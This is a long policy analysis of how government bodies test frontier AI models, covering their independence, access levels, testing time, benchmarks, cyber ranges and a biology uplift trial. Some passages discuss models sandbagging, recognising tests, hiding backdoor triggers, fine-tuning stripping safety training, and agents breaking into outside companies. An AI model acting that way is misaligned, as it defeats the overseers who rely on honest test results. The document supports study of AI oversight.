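National laboratories are the natural partners for weapons questions because they already have security-cleared staff and secure rooms, and they don't sell AI models. AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised that partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. The criticism has some force, since a defence laboratory is likely to take more interest in weapons than in a chatbot that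 gives bad medical advice. That is a reason for the testing body to set the questions itself, but it still needs weapons specialists to judge answers that its engineers can't, such as a recipe for a nerve agent.

Contractors can supply specialists whom a public body couldn't keep busy all year. But a company that tests models for the government may also want developers as customers, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses them, or look less hard for one. Governments can ask contractors to name their clients and can repeat a sample of their tests, though repeating tests requires some skilled government staff.

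Universities suit slower questions, such as how AI changes employment or which statistical methods give reliable scores. Their researchers want to publish, which rules out secret work but lets others check the methods. Some of AISI's outside research goes through the Alignment Project, which funds work on getting AI systems to behave as intended. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined the project, and in February DSIT (2026) listed academics and a Google DeepMind scientist on its advisory board. Company involvement is less of a problem here than in a test of the company's own model, because other researchers can read and challenge the results.

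Routine testing is the easiest work for a testing body to hand to others. The Tony Blair Institute argued that developers and deployers should be responsible for showing that their systems are safe, and that they could buy the necessary tests from private companies. Governments could help create this market with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a service once someone offers one that meets a stated standard. AISI would develop the standards and run tests itself only where doing so advanced the science.

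Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a similar plan. AISI would help write the requirements for testing companies, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks that laboratories and inspectors are competent, would certify the companies that met them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would spare new companies the cost of building their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Britain to need domestic testing companies for systems in critical infrastructure. They concede that AISI's role in the plan goes beyond its current remit, and that widening the remit would take a political decision.

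Such a market, like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, would suit ordinary systems better than the few most capable models, because testers have to invent new methods for those models and may need state secrets. If AISI has to train and advise a whole industry, it may also have less time for the most capable models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to avoid this kind of overstretch.

### The US centre in 2026

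Money and staff don't guarantee that a testing body can report what it finds. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the US centre. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. An official said that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, the White House had Burns removed after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. If so, Burns lost the job because of the kind of experience that AISI looked for in its leaders.

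The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, MeriTalk reported. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over in the meantime and was still doing both jobs in early November.

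The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November ABC News reported that publication still hadn't resumed. The centre's place in government was also changing. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. But ABC News, citing two former officials, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

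Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Public servants may also censor themselves if they believe that an unwelcome result could end their careers. That belief would be understandable after Burns's removal. The loss of published reports makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the government did.

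Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. That is plausible. The centre has a part in the government's framework for testing models before release, which an executive order called for in June 2026, and its warnings are of very little use if they arrive after a launch. With $10 million and no permanent director, the centre may also need a powerful backer to get answers from other agencies.

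The dates don't establish whether the White House was responsible for the halt in publication. Publication stopped before the reported move, but Reuters also cites a Commerce official as saying that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. White House officials may therefore have been involved well before Congress noticed the missing reports. A staff shortage could also explain the halt, since the centre had lost people below the director as well.

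Later events would give better evidence. The centre will have gained influence if its budget grows and officials delay or restrict a model because of its results, and it will have kept some independence if it publishes a finding that embarrasses the administration or a favoured company. Neither had happened by early November, which favours the critics for now. The centre could also become more influential inside government while the public learns less from it, and an administration might be content with that.

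### Independence and accountability in Britain

AISI is close to political power too. Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while serving as AISI's chief technology officer. In November 2026 AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Narayan, the responsible minister, sits in the cabinet. Yet AISI has published an account of its own failure to control an agent, as well as test results that name OpenAI's models. A testing body can evidently be close to a head of government and still publish. British ministers have allowed this so far, but a later government could stop it without asking Parliament to change the law.

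A body inside a ministry is also exposed to reorganisations unrelated to its work. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and merged its work into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, was concerned that such a change would take twelve months, the time it takes to produce three generations of the most advanced models. He asked the government to make sure AISI kept its momentum.

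The Tony Blair Institute had proposed a more secure position two years earlier. Parliament would set up AISI by statute as an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not manage from day to day. AISI would stay advisory so that companies kept cooperating. As a warning, the Institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government had planned to make independent but never did. The Institute thought this had made the centre less effective.

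The paper also cited NIST as a respected technical body without regulatory powers. That example has looked weaker since 2026, because the US centre is part of NIST and still lost its first choice of director within days. Technical prestige is useful, but a statute could address this specific problem by giving the director a fixed term, limiting the grounds for dismissal and requiring the body to publish its results by a deadline unless it states a security reason not to.

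ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and turn AISI into a regulator that can enforce safety standards. Ministers have avoided committing to this. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made the same point to the House of Lords in October. Oversight at the point of use does little to address the risks of the most advanced models, which can be dangerous before any hospital or bank uses them.

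The MPs' report lists the lack of a statutory right to examine models among ten gaps in British policy. It leaves the decision about which risks to accept to the government, which is accountable to Parliament, rather than to the testers. This seems right because, although scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power station, voters can't remove them for accepting too much risk on the public's behalf.

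An independent AISI would still have to answer to Parliament, and its record there is mixed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026 and got no confirmation until September. AISI then offered a date that fell in a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to AISI's director, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that public institutions shouldn't treat Parliament this way. AISI gave evidence in October, in a session described in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A statute that loosened ministers' control would need to strengthen Parliament's, for example by requiring the director to appear before a committee every few months.

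In the United States, a statute might give a testing body less protection. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be independent of the president, but a reader of Bullock's article wrote that the president can dismiss its members at will since a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026. If Congress created an independent testing body, the president might be able to dismiss its director too. A legal duty to publish results could then be more useful than guaranteed tenure, because it would also bind the next director.

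## Getting access to models

Even skilled testers with a well-chosen question can learn very little about a model if they can use it only as a customer would. Developers can give them much more access, up to letting them examine the model's inner workings, but deeper access costs developers more and could expose more of their secrets. The European Commission can require developers to provide access, but the British and American testing bodies have to ask for it.

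### From the public product to the developer's files

Testers with a subscription to the public product can see what an ordinary customer gets. They can check, for example, whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and repeat the check every month in case the developer has changed something. This costs the developer nothing and exposes no secrets. But testing can start only after release, and the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' requests may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics.

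A programming interface with higher limits solves that last problem, because the testers' own software can send thousands of requests and vary settings such as how long the model reasons. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. That would take a month at 100 messages a day, but perhaps an afternoon through the interface. If the developer gives testers access before launch, it can still fix what they find. It has to pay for the computing and keep an unfinished model running, but reveals little about the model's design. Testers may have to reveal confidential questions, however, because a developer that records their requests can read them and could train its next model on them.

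Tests of a model's abilities require a version without safeguards. To provide one, the developer can turn off the filters that screen requests and answers, and can supply a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Testers can compare this version with the public one to see how much the safeguards achieve. However, a dishonest tester, or anyone who steals the login, could misuse the unrestricted model, for example to plan a cyberattack.

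Some developers also let testers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the testers choose. Training a model to refuse often hides an ability without removing it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It is most useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model too. The right settings can take weeks or months to find, so testers who don't get the developer's code may fine-tune the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. If the examples that broke the safeguards leaked, attackers could reuse them.

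Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the full text helps testers understand a failure. A model that works out the correct laboratory procedure and then gives a vague answer has the ability, even if it scores poorly. The text may also show that the model recognised the test. Sharing the text takes almost no effort, and Charnock and colleagues class it with the shallowest kinds of access, well below fine-tuning. Developers mainly worry that competitors could train their own models on it. Testers can't assume the text is accurate, because the reasons a model gives for an answer often differ from the process that produced it.

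Access to a model's internals starts with the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. If the dangerous answer in the earlier example is a single word, testers can read its one-in-a-thousand probability from one request instead of sending 3,000. This doesn't work for long tasks, where a model can reach the same result in countless ways. Deeper access includes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations, the values it computes while handling a request. Testers can use these to calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer, or they can alter the activations directly.

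Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can find cases of pandering by asking questions, but can't prove that there are no others. However, if a separate program can't predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user seems conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. This result would be much stronger evidence against pandering than a set of answers in which the auditor found none.

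Access to a model's weights is the most dangerous kind to grant, since anyone who copies them has the product. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and running the testers' analyses there. Testers can first practise on a mock model. Developers can also invite testers into a secure room, much as nuclear operators admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

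Documents and staff can provide information that testing can't. Training data may show where a model learned about a particular virus, and internal test results show outside testers what the developer has already tried. Developers can share this information in small amounts. OpenAI, for example, assured METR, a non-profit testing organisation, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Answering questions takes engineers' time, and a tester who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements and expiring accounts reduce this risk, which Casper and colleagues suspect is smaller than the risk from employees who leave for a competitor.

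### The 2024 argument against testing from outside

In January 2024, outside testers of the leading closed models relied almost entirely on black-box access, which means sending requests and reading the replies. Grey-box access includes some internal information, and white-box access is full access. Casper and colleagues argued that month that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

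Black-box testers can't try every possible request, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. And because testers see only that something went wrong, they can't say much about how to repair it.

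The paper also pointed out that attackers weren't limited to black-box methods. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, by using the weights of an open model, and then tried them on the closed ones. A tester who can only type requests may therefore be less well equipped than the attackers the test is meant to anticipate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that outputs are direct evidence of how a system will behave in practice, that the method works whatever is inside the model, and that it exposes fewer secrets. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when testers need more, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

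Since then, outputs have become weaker evidence of how a system behaves in practice, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes internal access more valuable, but most of the evidence for white-box methods still comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues found no case, as of January 2026, of outside testers trying full white-box access on a closed model. Black-box testing has meanwhile kept finding serious problems. It seems such testing can often show that a model is dangerous but is poor at showing that one is safe.

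### What testers actually get

Outside testers still mostly get black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning text. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), deeper access is "currently highly limited", and the developer decides who gets it.

Government bodies get better access than most outside testers. NIST said in May 2026 that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both AISI and the US centre several versions of their filters, with details of how the filters worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they assigned to requests. This helped testers look for gaps in the filters much faster than they could have by trial and error. Developers have been more guarded about training data. Charnock and colleagues found none that had disclosed more than broad outlines.

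One proposal defines three levels of access so that testers and developers can at least describe what they have agreed on. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests before release, safeguards-off versions, reasoning text | Outlines of the training data, safeguards and internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
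| 2 | Fine-tuning and word probabilities | Internal test methods and tool settings | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Full internal states | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Releases that depend on the test result |

Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer level 2 now without serious security risks. But their level 1 includes at least 20 business days of testing, and some tests of leading models have been too short to meet it.

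### Voluntary agreements

The US centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its old name. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the developers. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems, so the government doesn't have to show the company its test questions about weapons. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased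 models.

The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period, a right to see weights or a penalty for withholding a model. Flexible terms let testers and developers adapt the arrangements to each model without changing a law, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has done what it agreed to do.

The newer federal framework for testing before release is also voluntary and even harder to check. The executive order behind it called for up to 30 days of early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* opposes accepting AI outputs on "institutional faith" where people could ask for verifiable evidence, an objection that applies equally to a testing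 scheme with secret terms.

AISI's access also depends on cooperation, and the US government interrupted that access in September 2026. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

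The dispute was short, but even a short dispute matters when a developer can launch a model in a few weeks. It also showed that a government can't always get access to a model, even when the developer is willing to give it. A British legal right to test models would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, though it might have left them with conflicting orders from two governments.

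### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), published by a law firm, lists powers to request documents, obtain models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, mainly under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act.

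If the AI Office suspects that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, it would normally start with Article 91, which lets it require the developer to hand over documents and answer questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office can't judge whether a developer is meeting its obligations. A developer that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined.

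If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. For models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, it can also run an evaluation to investigate risks that affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

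The European Commission's online edition of *Article 92* sets out how the Commission can get access to an AI model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request for access, giving the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. The developer has to comply, and the Commission can test the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts.

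The law itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the interface, so that a developer can't provide a connection too slow to use. Where necessary, it can have the developer turn off its logs to keep the test questions secret. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

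When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing. These checks are sensible, but as with hiring, applying them strictly could exclude many of the most experienced testers.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its power to do so took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

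By October the Commission was also looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both developers how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

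All of these steps relied on what the companies chose to write, and none was an evaluation under Article 92. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders asking for the Commission to use its full powers, starting with evaluations. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as their test results and use of computing power. The second request is at least as important as the first, because the Commission needs skilled testers as well as legal powers.

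The Commission is legally entitled to see more of a model than either the American or the British body. But the US centre, which can't compel developers to cooperate, had finished more than 40 evaluations before the Commission's powers took effect. Consulting the Board, questioning the developer and setting deadlines also take time that testers rarely have before a launch. Voluntary access seems better suited to routine testing, with legal powers reserved for cases where a developer refuses or gives answers that aren't credible.

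### Time before release

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but testers often get much less. Anthropic gave outside testers about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have offered more than the Code's 20 days.

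In one to three weeks, testers can run public benchmarks, try known attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design a new test around something the model did early on, build special tools for it or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Twenty business days is enough time to do some of this.

In the earlier illustrative budget, a thorough test took eight people six weeks, or 48 person-weeks. One week of access gives the same team 8 person-weeks, and 20 business days give it 32. The team can make up some of the difference by building its tests in advance and practising on the developer's previous model. It can't prepare in the same way for an ability that no earlier model had, which may be what the government most needs to know about.

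Better access can partly compensate for lack of time. Access to word probabilities reduces the number of requests a test needs, and a good account of the developer's own tests saves testers from repeating them. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use if testers have only five days to read them and test the model. Some hidden triggers are also very hard to find from outside, however long testers have.

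Longer testing takes up developers' staff and may delay a launch. A developer also often keeps improving a model during those 20 days, so customers may get a different version from the one the testers saw. To address this, the developer could name the exact version it supplies, report later changes and leave a few days for testers to repeat part of the test on the final model. This is more practical than ending the test early, which would avoid the mismatch but make the test worse.

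For example, suppose the early version solved 60 of 200 hacking tasks. If the final version solves 66 of the same tasks, the difference could easily be chance. If it solves 90, the model has probably become more capable, and the earlier result is no longer a safe basis for releasing it. If there's no time to repeat the tests, the testers should say that their findings apply only to the earlier version. They should also keep access to that version after launch, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a later difference in results comes from the model or from a mistake in the test.

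### Signs of thin access

Casper and colleagues concluded that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose what access they had. A test report should therefore state which version was tested, which safeguards were on, how many days the testing lasted, and what the testers asked for but didn't get. If this information is missing, a reader should assume black-box access and a short test, since that is what most outside testers get.

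Refusals can also make a model's knowledge hard to measure. Suppose a model refuses 15 of 20 virology questions and answers 3 of the other 5 correctly. Its score is 15% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if they are left out. A report that gives only the 15% could falsely reassure readers. Neither number measures the model's knowledge well, because it may know some of the answers it withheld, and the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. To get a better measure, the testers need a version of the model that will answer all 20.

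Readers should also check whether the testers' access supports their conclusions. After a four-day test, testers can fairly report that they found no working attack, but not that the model resists attack. Testers who say a model isn't deliberately underperforming should at least have read its reasoning text, and preferably have fine-tuned the model or examined its internal states. If they say their findings agree with the developer's, it matters whether they read the developer's results or, like METR, only received an assurance.

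Limited access can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, as well as less. Testers who are short of time may count a success that repeated runs would have shown to be a fluke. Results obtained with the safeguards off, like those from the Zero Energy range, can also overstate what customers could get the model to do.

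## Building benchmarks and other tests

A testing body with access to a model still needs a good test to run on it. It can use a published benchmark, but developers can train their models on anything published, and the benchmark's creators probably didn't design it to inform government decisions. Testing bodies therefore build many of their own tests or pay companies to build them.

### From a harm to a test

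Test builders start by describing a harm precisely enough to recognise it. "AI helps fraudsters" is too vague to test, but "A gang uses an AI model to talk pensioners out of their savings by telephone" identifies the attacker, the tool and the victim.

The builders then break the harm into steps. The gang has to find people to call, win their trust, persuade them to send money and collect it before a bank intervenes. The most useful step to test is the one people find hardest, since a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. The hardest step here is probably winning trust, which can take a skilled talker many hours per victim and so limits how many people the gang can rob.

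The obstacle to creating a biological threat is more likely to be skill than materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that people of modest means can get the equipment and reagents for one, which isn't true of a nuclear threat. A test of whether a model can list the right equipment would therefore miss the more likely obstacle.

After choosing a step, test builders write tasks that resemble it as closely as safety and money allow. For the fraud test, a model could spend an hour on the phone with volunteers who have play money and know that some callers are dishonest. A multiple-choice quiz about persuasion would be far cheaper, but a model might answer it well and still be bad at persuading people in conversation.

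Experts who didn't write the tasks should check them, ideally by attempting them without seeing the answers. If they disagree with the author, the benchmark's builders correct the task or drop it. Mistakes in the answer key matter most when testing the best models. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably been exposed to the key.

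The builders also need a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same tasks without the model. A model that gets money from 20% of volunteers in a test should worry officials if experienced salespeople manage 5%, but much less if they manage 40%. The baseline should come from amateurs if officials fear that the model will turn amateurs into competent criminals, and from professionals if they fear that it will replace professionals.

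Evaluators should fix the scoring rule before anyone sees a result. Pass-or-fail scoring suits tests of whether a model can cause a harm at all, while partial credit shows progress before a model gets that far. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, groups the 32 steps of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones into nine milestones and gives a model credit for each one it reaches.

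Finally, the builders keep the test questions secret but publish how they made them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that publishing the questions makes the scores less trustworthy, because models can learn the answers, while publishing the procedure lets outsiders judge whether the test is any good. Builders can release a few sample questions that they never use for scoring, and keep a list of everyone who has seen the rest.

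Agencies that have never built a test can get some help from a draft guide that NIST published in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the guide as a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals.

### Question sets

A set of written questions is the cheapest kind of test to run on many models. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests and training data, published one, DualChem, in October 2026 as part of its joint research with the US centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose the subject. Government specialists then advised on the benchmark's scope and the types of question. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules,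 and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked each one.

Each question could come from an honest chemist or from someone planning harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can produce a good material or a bad one. Older safety tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse from their wording alone.

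*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help, an uplift of 16 percentage points. With help, they did roughly as well as the average model alone and much worse than the best. If they were using one of the best models, they would have scored higher by copying its answers. The result is also weak evidence about people who have never studied chemistry, who might gain more from a model or might not understand its answers.

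The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts'.

Answering an ambiguous question isn't always a mistake, because a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that a model's own judgement of the risk has so little influence on what it does. A developer can't fix that just by teaching the model to recognise more risks. The developer would have to connect the judgement to the response, or rely on other safeguards, such as checking who the customer is.

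DualChem measures written answers, but answering correctly is not the same as making a chemical. The same gap exists in biology, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far existing evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. To estimate it better, testers have to let the model, or a person using it, carry out the task.

### Simulated networks

Hacking is the easiest dangerous activity to simulate, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. AISI started in 2023 by asking models questions in chat, then gave them "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness in a small system to find hidden text. No model had completed any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s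 cyber capabilities*.

But the puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack needs many in sequence. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were also too simple and rarely included defenders watching for an intruder. AISI therefore began to build its own cyber ranges, basing them on its analysis of how AI might cause harm and using a mix of operating systems and realistic network layouts.

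Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had scored attempts only as pass or fail, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

The record of steps also helps explain failures. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers. AISI sensibly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

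After the first success, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It built a range called Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts took five months to build it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did.

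GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in every completed run, so they can be compared by cost and time but not by success rate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Cost also matters to officials because it affects how many people could afford such an attack.

Several features made the range easier than AISI wanted. It had automatic protective software but no security team. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error in a router also gave the models access to protected parts of the network that they should have been able to reach only by breaking into other machines first. AISI can't tell from these runs how often the models would have completed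 that stage, but it could find out by correcting the error and repeating the test.

Other features may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real target. It had no neglected old systems and no staff to make mistakes, while most real organisations have plenty of both. It also had no cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. Zorz adds that AISI expected better tools, a larger budget or human guidance to improve the models' results. The perfect success rate is good evidence that these models can work out an attack on a well-configured network by themselves, but officials shouldn't treat it as an estimate of how often they would break into a real company.

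Ranges are complicated, so they can have faults like this one, and AISI deserves credit for disclosing it. A builder can catch some of these faults by having human testers attack the range before any model does, and asking them to look for unintended shortcuts as well as to win.

### Human trials

Some harms require a person to do physical work, which software can't simulate well. Testers can instead measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people and not to others.

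*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Most earlier trials were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

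An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using models, so that any difference between the groups wouldn't simply reflect who knew how to write a request.

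The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant used a code name, and two couriers with no role in the judging mixed the samples from both groups.

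The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference is almost meaningless, because two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

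Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure would have been, but it makes a tenfold effect look very unlikely.

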